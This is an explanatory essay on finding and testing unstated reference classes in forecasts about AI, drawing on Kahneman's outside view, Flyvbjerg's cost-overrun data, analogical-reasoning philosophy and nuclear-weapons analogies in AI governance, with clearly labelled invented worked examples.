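# Finding and testing unstated reference classes in forecasts about AI

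## Reference classes and why forecasts leave them unstated

A reference class is a group of past cases from which a forecaster predicts a new one. For example, a life insurer pricing a policy for a fifty-year-old looks at how long other fifty-year-olds lived. People who forecast AI reason this way too. Someone who expects AI to change the economy slowly may be thinking of electricity, which factories took decades to adopt, while someone who expects a sudden acceleration may be thinking of the industrial revolution. But forecasters often don't name the group, and they seldom defend it when they do, so readers can check little except whether the conclusion sounds right.

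### The inside view and the outside view

The standard example comes from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and a LessWrong post, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, quotes it at length. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how many months the team still needed to hand a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked a colleague, an expert on curriculum development, to recall other teams that had started a curriculum from nothing, and how long they had taken from a comparable stage.

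After a long silence, the expert said that about 40 percent of similar teams had given up. He could not think of any among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He said their own team was, if anything, slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

The estimates on the slips of paper are inside views, predictions from the details of the case itself and the mechanisms at work in it. The expert's answer is an outside view, a prediction from the record of similar cases that leaves aside the details of the new one. The other curriculum teams are the reference class, and the team's own project is the target case, the future event or system being forecast. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class, such as the 40 percent of teams that gave up. Forecasters also use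 the term loosely for an average, such as a typical time to completion. Retelling the story in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the result of the outside view a baseline prediction, the one to make about a case when you know only its category. He also concedes that his colleague's informal survey fell short of scientific standards.

The inside and outside views can disagree just as sharply over small jobs. LessWrong's glossary entry *Inside/Outside View* describes a worker who can do a fifth of a project each day and so expects to finish in five days. But the worker has finished every earlier project just before its deadline, and this one is due in thirty days, so the outside view predicts that it will take nearly thirty days.

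Kahneman and Lovallo blame a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. In 1976, the curriculum expert already knew how other teams had fared, but the estimate he wrote on his slip fell in the same range as everybody else's, 18 to 30 months. He did not use those teams as a reference class until somebody asked.

### One case, several base rates

Nobody disputed which projects Kahneman's team should compare theirs with, but the English logician John Venn saw that there is usually much room for dispute. The blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces a passage from *The Logic of Chance* (1876) in which Venn began with the statistic that eight out of ten men aged fifty live eleven years more. From this we can easily estimate the chance that John Smith, aged fifty, will reach sixty-one. Venn then supposed that we start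 with John Smith and have to find the group ourselves. Smith is a man of fifty, but he also has an occupation, a home town and a medical history, and each of these places him among people with a different death rate. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone do not settle which to use.

Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, compared what transport projects cost with what planners had estimated when they decided to build. Suppose a city now budgets $1 billion for a railway tunnel. The project belongs to at least two reference classes, railways and tunnels.

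| Reference class | Projects | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation | Forecast for a $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 points | $1.447 billion |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 points | $1.338 billion |

Both choices are defensible, and they lead to forecasts $109 million apart. Some of that gap may be chance, because 33 projects with so wide a spread are too few to estimate an average to within ten points. A bigger sample would fix that, but the city would still have to choose which row to use. The city could also pool these projects with Flyvbjerg's 167 roads, whose average overrun was 20.4 percent, which would lower the average for all 258 to about 27.6 percent. This pooled class is the largest, but it resembles the tunnel least. Railway tunnels would be the closest match, but they have no row of their own.

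Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable figures exist. His advice doesn't settle which class to use when there are good figures for two classes but none for their overlap. According to *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, philosophers who follow him widely hold that no inference can be drawn in that case. The article argues that one can often still reach an informative conclusion. The tunnel seems to bear this out, since on either row the city should expect to overspend by about a third or more. Rival classes do less harm when they lead to similar forecasts, but in forecasts about AI they frequently lead to opposite ones.

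Forecasters who cite no statistics still face the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises both when probability is equated with frequency and under versions of the other main accounts, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Someone who gives an outcome a 10 percent chance "as a judgement call" still has to classify the outcome somehow, and a different classification could have produced a different number.

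### The evidence behind the outside view

The outside view owes its good name largely to research on construction budgets and on forecasting tournaments.

Flyvbjerg's data on cost overruns come from 20 countries and span 70 years. Nine in ten projects cost more than planned, and estimates did not improve over time. He takes this as evidence against the usual excuse that planners merely lacked good data and methods. If that were the cause, estimates would be too high as well as too low, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. Forecasts of road traffic are too high about as often as they are too low, but rail ridership was on average 51.4 percent below forecast across 25 projects.

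Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, offer two explanations. Some promoters knowingly quote low costs to win approval ahead of competing projects. Others deceive themselves by taking the inside view. They start from a plan, treat its figure as realistic and add too small a contingency, because people adjust too little from the first number they see. In 1987 the company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances; by Flyvbjerg's figures, construction costs ran 80 percent over budget. In one set of experiments that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, psychology students took 55 days on average to complete their honours theses, 22 days more than they had predicted, even though the researchers asked for their predictions late in the year.

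Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting as the remedy. A planner collects finished projects of the same type, works out how much each one overran, and raises the new budget to match. Collins notes in *The outside view* that this takes little calculation, since in the simplest case the forecast is the average for the class. Planners have used the method on the Edinburgh tram and on London's Crossrail. The argument for it is good, but Flyvbjerg's tables don't test it. They show that promoters' own forecasts erred in a consistent direction, without comparing planners who used reference classes with planners who did not. The correction will work if the next railway resembles the last 58, and seventy years without improvement is a decent reason to think that it will.

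Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested training in political forecasting during four yearly tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each year volunteers gave probabilities for 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of the volunteers to a course of less than an hour, which taught them to use comparison classes and base rates, among other things, and gave the rest no training. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who puts 70 percent on an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. The trained volunteers did better than the untrained ones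 in all four years, by 6 to 11 percent.

Because the course taught several principles together, that result cannot show how much comparison classes contributed. Chang and colleagues also looked at the principles individually. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles lay behind each explanation they wrote, and they wrote some 6,700 explanations. Comparison classes had the clearest link with accuracy of any principle. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because the researchers did not randomly assign forecasters to use comparison classes on some questions and avoid them on others, and the people who use them may be better forecasters anyway. The same data link post-mortems with worse accuracy, and the researchers' explanation is that people usually write a post-mortem after getting something wrong.

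Nearly all of this evidence concerns new cases much like the recorded ones, such as another metro or another assignment for students who had written them before. Chang and colleagues claim that the outside view also helps with events that sceptics call one of a kind, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. Their claim has some support, since anyone could have put Greece into a dozen different classes, and forecasters who faced such choices all year still came out ahead. Novelty alone does not rule out a class either. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study of 44 pioneering chemical plants, which on average cost over twice the first estimate to build, and a firm planning another such plant could use that figure. But the tournament forecasters got their answers soon, on questions with clear outcomes, and the plants were all the same kind of project. A forecast about machines that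 can do most human work has no earlier instance to count, and its author may wait decades to learn whether it was right. The research does not show how well outside views work for such forecasts.

### The unstated class as a missing premise

Even so, AI forecasters use outside views constantly. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reviewed AI predictions from across the literature and sorted their methods into six rough kinds. Causal models work out what will happen from known facts and laws, as physics does. Non-causal models extend a pattern without explaining what drives it; the paper's example is Moore's law, the long, regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The other four are the outside view, philosophical arguments (that AI is impossible, say, or that its builders must first solve some particular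 problem), expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Many predictions mix several of these methods, and the scheme is only meant to help organise the analysis.

A forecaster who takes the outside view groups specific examples together and claims that they all belong to one underlying trend. For example, a forecaster might notice that transistor counts, hard drives, network capacity and pixels per dollar have all grown exponentially, place AI in the same category, and conclude that AI will grow exponentially too. The outside view is hard to separate from non-causal models, because a forecaster who extends a single curve also groups cases by treating future points as the same kind of thing as past ones.

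Armstrong and colleagues write that forecasters often take the outside view without saying so, and that "rarely is it justified why these examples are grouped together", apart from a general appeal to plausibility or similarity. They give no figures for "often" or "rarely", so the remark is an informed impression. They conclude that spotting these uses is part of uncovering a prediction's hidden assumptions.

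Logicians call an argument with an unspoken premise an enthymeme, and Armstrong and colleagues borrow the term "enthymematic gaps" for such assumptions. Written out in full, the argument about exponential growth runs like this:

1. Transistor counts, hard drives, network capacity and pixels per dollar grew exponentially.
2. Progress in AI resembles them in whatever made them grow exponentially.
3. So progress in AI will be exponential.

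Anyone can look up the first line, and the third more or less follows from the first two. The uncertainty is in the second line, which forecasts usually omit. It argues that the target case is similar enough to belong in the class, and it could easily be false. Transistors and disks are hardware, and it is at least an open question whether a program's abilities grow as its hardware does.

Armstrong and colleagues give another example of how supplying a missing premise can help. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could match the human mind, because any sufficiently complex, consistent formal system contains a true statement (its Gödel sentence) that it cannot prove, whereas a person can see that the statement is true. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this argument assumes a real program on a real computer behaves more like an all-knowing formal system than like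 a human being. This is also an assumption about which group computer programs belong in. Lucas may be right or wrong about it, but his opponents now have a specific claim to dispute.

On this approach, the forecaster need not have had the premise consciously in mind. An analyst may construct it, as long as the purpose is to find the real point of disagreement and not to win an argument. Stating the premise normally weakens the forecast, because the forecast then covers only futures in which the premise is true. This leaves more uncertainty about the future, but the narrower forecast is more likely to be true.

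### The dispute over the term

Armstrong and colleagues used "outside view" for grouped examples. By 2021, people in the same circles were also using it for many other things. That year, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed everything he could remember hearing people call the outside view. The list included reference class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or to markets, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. His list of things that people call the inside view was just as mixed, and Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both lists.

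Kokotajlo's chief complaint was that the term "outside view" can give a claim authority it hasn't earned. Studies support reference class forecasting in certain settings, but someone who merely finds a claim weird can call it unlikely "on the outside view" and seem to have the support of those studies too. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He also complained that he could not tell, without asking, whether a speaker had a dataset or a hunch. He advised dropping the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and naming the method instead. For comparisons with few cases or a loose resemblance, he suggested the word "analogy", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed a rule for telling an analogy from a true reference class. The EA Forum's reference entry *Inside vs. outside view* now mentions Kokotajlo's proposal alongside the several senses of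 the terms.

One reader who replied to the post disagreed, defending the broad usage because most items on the list rely on the same kind of statistical reasoning. Someone who defers to experts treats a claim as one of the many on which experts have given opinions, and expects them to be right about as often as usual. Distrust of weird claims works the same way. Someone handed a flyer about a secret cancer treatment made of entangled particles groups it with other weird claims on flyers, nearly all of them false, instead of working through the quantum mechanics. Extending a trend relies on the observation that long-running trends do not usually stop abruptly. The reader conceded that averaging several methods does not fit. Kokotajlo had partly anticipated this defense. He wrote that intuition itself is arguably a fuzzy kind of reference class forecasting, but that it is easy to see patterns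 if you squint.

The reply is more useful for showing where reference classes go unstated than for defending the word. If distrust of weird claims is based on a reference class of weird claims, it is reasonable to ask which claims belong to that class and how many of them turned out false. Until someone has at least a rough answer, the results from railways and tournaments do not support the distrust.

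### Why forecasters leave the class out

Kokotajlo's remark about intuition suggests that many forecasters do not know they are using a reference class. Someone who has watched several technology booms fizzle doubts the next one without consulting a list, and the doubt feels like common sense. In one of Kokotajlo's examples of clearer speech, the speaker is torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. Few published forecasts contain a sentence like that. To most people in the software business, "AI is a technology" sounds like a plain description, and anyone who accepts it as one has chosen a reference class without realizing it.

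Forecasters may also leave a class unstated because its record is discouraging. The curriculum team heard the record of similar teams and didn't object to the comparison, but they stopped discussing it because neither outcome in that record would have justified continuing. The promoters whom Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe have a financial motive, since drawing attention to how far earlier railways overspent would not help them win funding. It is harder to document whether such motives affect forecasts about AI, though people who raise money for AI projects or campaign against them have an interest in what the forecasts conclude.

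Once a forecast names its reference class, others can challenge it. The reader who defended the term "outside view" gave an example in the same discussion. Some people had argued that AI systems were reaching roughly the intelligence of insects just as computers reached roughly the power of insect brains, so human-level AI might arrive when computers matched the power of human brains. The reader compared this with earlier occasions when able people had likened the AI of their day to insects. Hans Moravec had done so around 1990, and Rodney Brooks had built a research programme on the comparison. Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that the machines of the 1970s had already reached the level of insects. Since people had formed this impression so easily before, it deserved some suspicion now.

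Another participant went through the list and argued that Bostrom's line was probably a quip, that Moravec might have meant only particular behaviours, such as following a pheromone trail, and that the latest comparison of machines with bees was a more serious attempt at measurement than anything the earlier writers had done. The reader partly conceded, concluding that the old cases count against claims made from loose impressions but much less against claims based on careful tests. The other participant could examine the cases because the reader had listed them instead of writing only that talk of insect-level AI "seemed premature".

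## How to find an unstated reference class and test it

The participant who went through the old comparisons between AI and insects had a list to work from. Forecasts seldom come with such a list, so the reader has to make one. Armstrong and colleagues found surprisingly little written on how to bring out a prediction's assumptions, and they call the work more an art than a science. An analyst can still do it methodically, drawing on the work of philosophers who studied analogy and statisticians who pool data from different studies.

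### Writing out the argument

Certain wordings are a sign that a forecaster has a group of cases in mind. The examples in this table are invented.

| Sign | Example | Class to look for |
|---|---|---|
| "Always" or "never" | "Companies always oversell new software" | Earlier software launches |
| "Every previous" | "Every previous wave of automation created new jobs" | Earlier waves of automation |
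| "History shows" | "History shows that governments regulate only after a disaster" | Earlier dangerous industries |
| A lone precedent | "AI needs its own Manhattan Project" | Large state research programmes |
| A fitted curve | "At this rate, the cost will halve again by next year" | Earlier points on the same curve |

A reference class is easy to miss when a forecast cites only one precedent, but a past event is evidence about a future one only if both are examples of the same kind of thing. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons contain many such precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses secrecy. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, despite tight security at its Los Alamos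 laboratory. Ord argues that ideas would leak from a secret AI project at a similar rate and that rivals would stay close behind. A team that put off safety research until just before it built a powerful system would then have very little time for it.

With the missing premise supplied, the argument runs:

1. Spies carried the key ideas of the Manhattan Project to a rival despite strict security.
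2. A secret AI project would resemble the Manhattan Project in whatever let the ideas out.
3. So the key ideas of a secret AI project would reach its rivals at a similar rate.

The second line should be one the forecaster would accept. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Schopenhauer's handbook on winning arguments opens with the trick of stretching an opponent's claim until it is easy to refute. If someone wrote "all secrets leak" as the second line of Ord's argument, they could refute that line easily but would learn nothing about AI projects.

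The next step is to list the members of the class. It helps to write a membership rule that doesn't mention the outcome, then look for everything that fits. In Ord's case the rule might be "secret state programmes to develop a new technology". That rule also covers the invention of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s by mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept it secret until 1997. Any list will be missing some members, because a programme that never leaked may still be secret, and this makes leaks look more common than they are.

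The analyst then names the outcome that the forecast carries over from the class to the target case. Armstrong and colleagues want it stated in a form that could turn out false. They mention a prediction that AI will reach an "Omega point" in 2040, which is hard to check until the reader works out what would count as one. Ord's argument contains two easily confused outcomes, that ideas leak and that rivals keep up. GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret, but American academics invented it independently within a few years and published it. So the British case counts against the claim that ideas leak but supports the claim that rivals keep up.

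Finally, the analyst names the property that is supposed to make the reference class's outcome apply to AI. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) call comparisons that leave this property out "gestalt analogies". People who call generative AI a new printing press may mean that it spreads text widely, that it weakens established authorities or that it speeds up cultural change, and each meaning would lead to a different conclusion. Qadri and colleagues propose making such a comparison specific by asking which human activity the technology enters (its site), how it organises that activity (its logic) and what technical mechanism puts that logic into practice. The same technology can have very different outcomes at different sites. In newspapers the telegraph shortened the time between an event and the report of it, while in commodity markets it reorganised trading and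 gave rise to modern financial speculation.

Qadri and colleagues also separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. A printing press makes thousands of identical copies wherever anyone runs it, but printing contributed to the break-up of the Catholic Church only where translators put texts into local languages and princes gave protection. So someone who expects AI to break up an institution because printing did has to find counterparts for the translators and the princes. Qadri and colleagues admit that the line between the two kinds is open to dispute. For example, AI systems may be opaque because of how they work or because their developers have spent too little on understanding them.

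### Common arguments from similarity

Forecasters who do defend their reference class tend to use one of a few arguments, most of which appear in the literature on nuclear weapons and AI.

The quickest way to find an unstated reference class is to look for a shared label, but a label is useful for forecasting only if the things it describes have behaved alike. Commentators speak of a US–Chinese "arms race" in AI, which implies a comparison with the Cold War. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject this label for AI competition as a whole and use it only for military uses of AI, because AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. "Dual-use", another common label, fits nuclear technology and AI equally well, but it also fits fertiliser and commercial aircraft.

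Other authors point to surface features that AI and nuclear technology share. According to Hatz, they often note that both came out of scientific breakthroughs, matter to military strategy and could do harm on a global scale. The scale of the harm is a good reason to care about getting AI right, but it is little evidence of whether secrecy would hold or inspections would work, which is what we are supposed to learn from nuclear history.

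An argument from shared mechanism claims that the same causes are at work in both cases, which need not look alike. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. Proposals to control the spread of advanced AI by controlling computer chips use this kind of argument. A chip doesn't look like uranium, but a government can restrict either one to stop others from building something, because the builder needs it and few suppliers can make it. An opponent can check each link in such an argument. Hatz reports two weak links acknowledged in the main proposal for chip controls: chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and nuclear technology has no close parallel to the release of a trained model, which others can then copy.

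Some studies compare AI today to nuclear technology between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, treating the two as the same stage of development. This assumes that much more powerful AI is coming, as the bomb was in 1940, which is part of what a forecaster would need to show. Researchers can also match the present to a different stage. Hatz observes that earlier works in her review often drew on the 1940s, while more recent ones often draw on later nuclear treaties and inspection agencies.

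The weakest argument for putting two cases in the same reference class is that nobody has pointed out a relevant difference between them. A search engine and a chatbot both answer questions, so a forecaster who knows nothing more might expect people to trace a chatbot's claims to their sources as easily as they do with search results. Qadri and colleagues argue that the two work on different principles. A search engine points to a document that has an author and an address, whereas a language model produces an answer from statistical patterns in its training text, where the separate sources can no longer be told apart. They think that looking up documents first and adding citations afterwards only partly fixes this. The difference existed before the forecaster knew of it, so the strength of the argument depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for differences.

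### Which similarities count

Counting the properties that two cases share can't settle a dispute over a reference class because, as Quine (1969) explained, any two things belong together in any number of sets. The count therefore depends entirely on what we agree to call a property. AI and nuclear weapons are both products of the twentieth century, both expensive and both the subject of films. We could extend this list indefinitely, and we could make an equally long one for AI and umbrellas.

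In his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing until we add in what respect. At an airport, a bystander sorts the luggage by shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and a passenger cares about who owns a bag and where it is going. Two suitcases can therefore be alike for the pilot but different for the passenger. For a forecaster, the similarities that matter are those that affect the outcome, such as the weight of the luggage rather than its colour if the question is whether the plane can take off.

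Even a long list of relevant-looking similarities leaves a gap. As *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* puts the problem, the fact that two objects share many properties often gives no support to the claim that they share some further one, and the argument needs additional premises. Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, showed in the 1960s where those premises belong. She set an analogy out as two columns. The proposal to control chips would look like this:

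| Controlling uranium | Controlling chips |
|---|---|
| Few states can enrich uranium | Few firms can make advanced chips |
| Radiation helps inspectors to find it | Chips emit no telltale radiation |
| Every new bomb needs more material | A trained model can be copied without training it again |
| Controls slowed the spread of bombs | Would controls slow the spread of advanced AI? |

The horizontal relations in the table are the similarities and differences between the two cases. The vertical relations connect the upper rows with the result at the bottom. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal in some acceptable sense, and she ruled out an analogy if the two cases are known to differ in a property essential to the result. The top row is a real similarity, and the next two rows are differences. Whether these differences ruin the argument depends on how much inspection and the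 scarcity of material each slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha sets two requirements for an argument by analogy. The known case must show a clear connection between the shared properties and the outcome, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would prevent it. A forecaster who can't explain how strict security failed at Los Alamos hasn't met the first requirement, however closely an AI laboratory resembles Los Alamos. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal scheme for analogical reasoning exists. The remaining checks can therefore expose a bad reference class, but confirming that a class is good also requires knowledge of the subject.

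### Looking for a property that splits the class

In 1971 the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon published a test of whether a class needs dividing. A class is homogeneous for an outcome if no known property C splits it into parts with different base rates, meaning that P(outcome | class and C) equals P(outcome | class) for every known C. We must be able to determine C without knowing the outcome. Otherwise, when the outcome is a leak, "projects that leaked" would perfectly split every class of secret projects.

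Suppose a list contains 40 secret projects, 16 of which leaked within five years, a base rate of 40 percent. Twelve of the 15 projects with over a thousand staff leaked, but only 4 of the 25 smaller ones did. The class is therefore not homogeneous, and a forecaster should give a large new project an 80 percent chance of leaking within five years and a small one 16 percent. Reichenbach preferred the narrowest class with reliable figures, but Salmon recommended the broadest homogeneous one, because splitting a class by an irrelevant property only reduces the data available for each estimate.

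The test is easy to abuse when there are few cases. Suppose three of six projects leaked, and a coin toss decides whether each project has some property. There is a 1 in 32 chance that the property will separate the two groups perfectly, with all three leaky projects having it and the others lacking it, or the reverse. Anyone who tries twenty such properties has a 47 percent chance of finding at least one that separates them perfectly. Much of the history that people cite about AI consists of half a dozen cases or fewer, so a property that separates the successes from the failures deserves little weight unless there was a reason to expect it to matter.

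### Comparing the target with the members

Salmon's test applies to the class itself, while Yudkowsky's rule compares the target case with the members of the class. If the target differs from the members more than they differ from one another, Yudkowsky says, the argument is an analogy rather than an outside view. He reasons that outside views worked well in experiments where the new case was of the same kind as the earlier ones. Someone who was late with the Christmas presents in each of the last ten years can predict this year's delay quite well, but picking five historical events with the same result and declaring AI to be the sixth is an analogy.

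One reader objected that the difference is a matter of degree, since treating this Christmas as similar to the last ten also takes a judgement, though an easier one. The rule also faces Goodman's problem, because it gives no measure of how much two cases differ. An analyst can repair this by applying the rule only to properties tied to the outcome. If the secret projects on a list employed between 2,000 and 10,000 people and the new one employs 5,000, its size is within their range. But if its main product is a computer file that a thief could copy, and none of theirs was, it differs from them in a way that matters a great deal for leaks.

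An argument that breaks Yudkowsky's rule can still be worth reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas from using them to justify conclusions, and Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* similarly distinguishes conceptual analogies from predictive ones. Hatz's main finding is that much of the nuclear literature doesn't depend on a close resemblance. Some authors borrow vocabulary from theories of deterrence. Others point out that in the 1940s governments seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, and argue that equally bold plans for AI therefore deserve consideration.

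Hatz also includes warnings among the uses that need little similarity, but her case for this is less convincing. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and one study in her review concludes that it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Someone who infers from this that rivals will reject an AI treaty favouring the leading country is making a prediction, which needs the same support as any other.

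### Predicting the members from one another

An analyst can test a reference class by leaving out one member, forecasting its outcome from the rest, recording the error and repeating this for every member. If the errors are large, the class is unlikely to give accurate forecasts of anything outside it.

Ortega, an author in Hatz's review, wants AI developers to report accidents and near misses, as nuclear plants and airlines do. Suppose a forecaster expects compulsory reporting to make AI safer because it made five other industries safer. These invented figures show how much serious accidents fell in the ten years after reporting began.

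| Industry | Actual fall | Average of the other four | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| B | 20% | 32.5% | 12.5 points |
| C | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| D | 40% | 27.5% | 12.5 points |
| E | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

The average fall is 30 percent, but the forecasts missed by an average of 15 percentage points. Anyone who predicts a 30 percent fall for AI should expect to miss by at least 15 points. The exercise can also show whether using a suggested property makes the forecasts more accurate. If accidents fell furthest in the industries that had concealed the most beforehand, forecasts that use this fact should miss by less.

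With enough data, researchers can choose a reference class by how well it has forecast past results. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, did this with 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019. To forecast a company's sales, they took a single measure, such as operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales), found the past company records closest to it on that measure, and used the growth that followed in those records as the forecast. They used only results known at the date of each forecast, then compared the forecast with the company's actual growth. If the classes are good, a tenth of companies should end up in the bottom tenth of their class, half in the bottom half, and so on. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple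 Reference Variables*, used several measures at once. Both studies checked nine such points. The next table gives the average gap between the expected and actual shares, in percentage points, for the best version of each method.

| Basis of the class | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures combined | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Past change in operating margin | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Whole market | 0.50 | 1.03 |
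| Size of sales | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Industry | 0.73 | 1.58 |

Analysts commonly compare a company with others in its industry, but this did worse than using the whole market as the reference class. The result is useful evidence against trusting a class just because its members share a label, but it is limited. The differences are small, and the measure checks only whether the range of outcomes in the class was right on average, so the whole market can score well even if its range is too wide to be of much use. Theising also tried 67,420 combinations of measures and settings for each forecast period, and picking the best from so many tends to overstate how good it is, though he scored them on very large samples. He also counted a forecast only if the company was still in the data when the result came due, and after ten years fewer than half were.

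A larger class gives a steadier base rate, but its members have to include cases less similar to the target. A base rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 members, the minimum in both studies, and about 1 point with 2,000. Theising and colleagues tried classes of the closest 1, 2.5 and 5 percent of the available records and found that size made little difference. The choice of measure mattered more. In the later study, the best classes contained companies that matched the target on at least one measure. Requiring a match on every measure can leave too few companies.

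AI forecasters can't search for the best class this way, because nobody has 300,000 records of technologies like AI. But they can copy how both studies built a new class around each company instead of sorting companies into fixed groups. A case near the edge of a ready-made group may be most similar to cases in a neighboring group. "Technologies" and "weapons" are ready-made groups, and AI may well lie near the edge of both.

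### Trying rival classes

Some forecasts fit two defensible reference classes. A railway tunnel, for example, belongs with both railways and tunnels. In such cases, the honest approach is to work out the forecast from each class and report the spread. The classes compared should include one that a critic of the forecast would choose.

Theising and colleagues use Amazon as an example. In 2018, analysts expected its sales to grow by 14 to 23 percent over the next year. Among companies whose margins had improved about as much as Amazon's, median growth was 3.7 percent, and about 21 percent of them grew by more than 15 percent. Among the very largest companies by sales, median growth was 2.3 percent, and about 14 percent of them grew by more than 15 percent. The analysts' forecasts looked optimistic compared with both classes, and Theising and colleagues advised the analysts to re-examine their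 reasons.

Amazon's sales then rose by about 20 percent. One result can't refute a class that gave fast growth a chance of one in five, or even one in seven. But Amazon had been growing quickly for years, and the two rival classes both left this out, even though they agreed closely with each other. Theising later found that past sales growth was one of the most useful measures to add. Armstrong and colleagues similarly point out that varying a model's settings tests whether its prediction is robust more than whether it is accurate. For models that are harder to check, they proposed the counterfactual resiliency test, which involves judging whether a pattern would have held if history had gone slightly differently.

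### Widening the forecast

The five industries in the accident example differ from one another, and AI will presumably differ from them as well. Statisticians who combine medical trials face the same problem, since a drug may work better in one hospital than in another. Their random-effects model assumes that each case has its own true value and that these values scatter around a common average. The range for a new case is then

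average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ² is the variance of the true values between cases, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of cases shrinks.

Suppose researchers measured each industry's fall in accidents with a standard error of 5 points, which is a variance of 25. The five measured falls have a variance of 250. Subtracting the measurement variance leaves τ² = 250 − 25 = 225, so the true falls typically lie about 15 points from their average. The squared standard error of the average is 250 ÷ 5 = 50. For a 95 percent range with five cases, t is 2.78, so the range for the new case is 30 ± 2.78 × √(225 + 50), or 30 ± 46, which runs from a 76 percent fall in accidents to a 16 percent rise.

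If the forecaster had assumed that reporting works equally well in every industry, the same data would have given 30 ± 4.4, or about 26 to 34 percent. That narrow range estimates a single effect common to all industries, but the data show that the effect varies between them. With only one precedent, the forecaster couldn't do the calculation at all, because one case doesn't show how much cases vary. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, acknowledge this as the "n=1 problem" of learning from nuclear history.

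Even the wide range depends on the assumption that the target is exchangeable with the members, meaning that, given what we know, swapping any two cases wouldn't change what we expect of them. Exchangeable cases can turn out very differently, as long as we can't tell beforehand which will come out higher. One way to check exchangeability is to imagine the six cases with their names covered. If uncovering the name "AI" would change the forecast for that case, AI is not exchangeable with the others, and the forecaster knows something the formula leaves out.

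Several of the other tests also assume exchangeability. The 15-point error from predicting the industries from one another applies to AI only if AI is exchangeable with them, and any base rate taken from a rival class requires the same of that class. Salmon's test and Yudkowsky's rule help us decide whether the assumption is reasonable, without presupposing it. A known property that shifts the outcome, or a target far from all the members, gives us grounds to expect something different of the target. Theising and colleagues needed a related assumption, that the link between a company's margins and its later growth stays much the same from decade to decade. Points on a rising curve are not exchangeable, since we expect the later ones to be higher, so someone who extends a curve has to assume instead that the pattern of growth will stay the same.

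### The objection that every case is unique

The objection that AI is unlike anything before it, and so fits no reference class, would rule out every outside view. The curriculum team in Israel was also unique in its members, subject and plan, yet it took about as long as the other teams.

An objection is useful only if the critic names a difference and explains how it would change the outcome. Suppose the critic says that private companies lead the development of AI, while governments built the bomb. This is true, and Hatz lists it among the differences that authors mention most. But we can't tell how it affects Ord's forecast until we know whether companies keep secrets better or worse than governments do. We can investigate this by comparing past projects of both kinds. The forecast should go up if company projects leaked more often, and stay the same if they leaked about as often.

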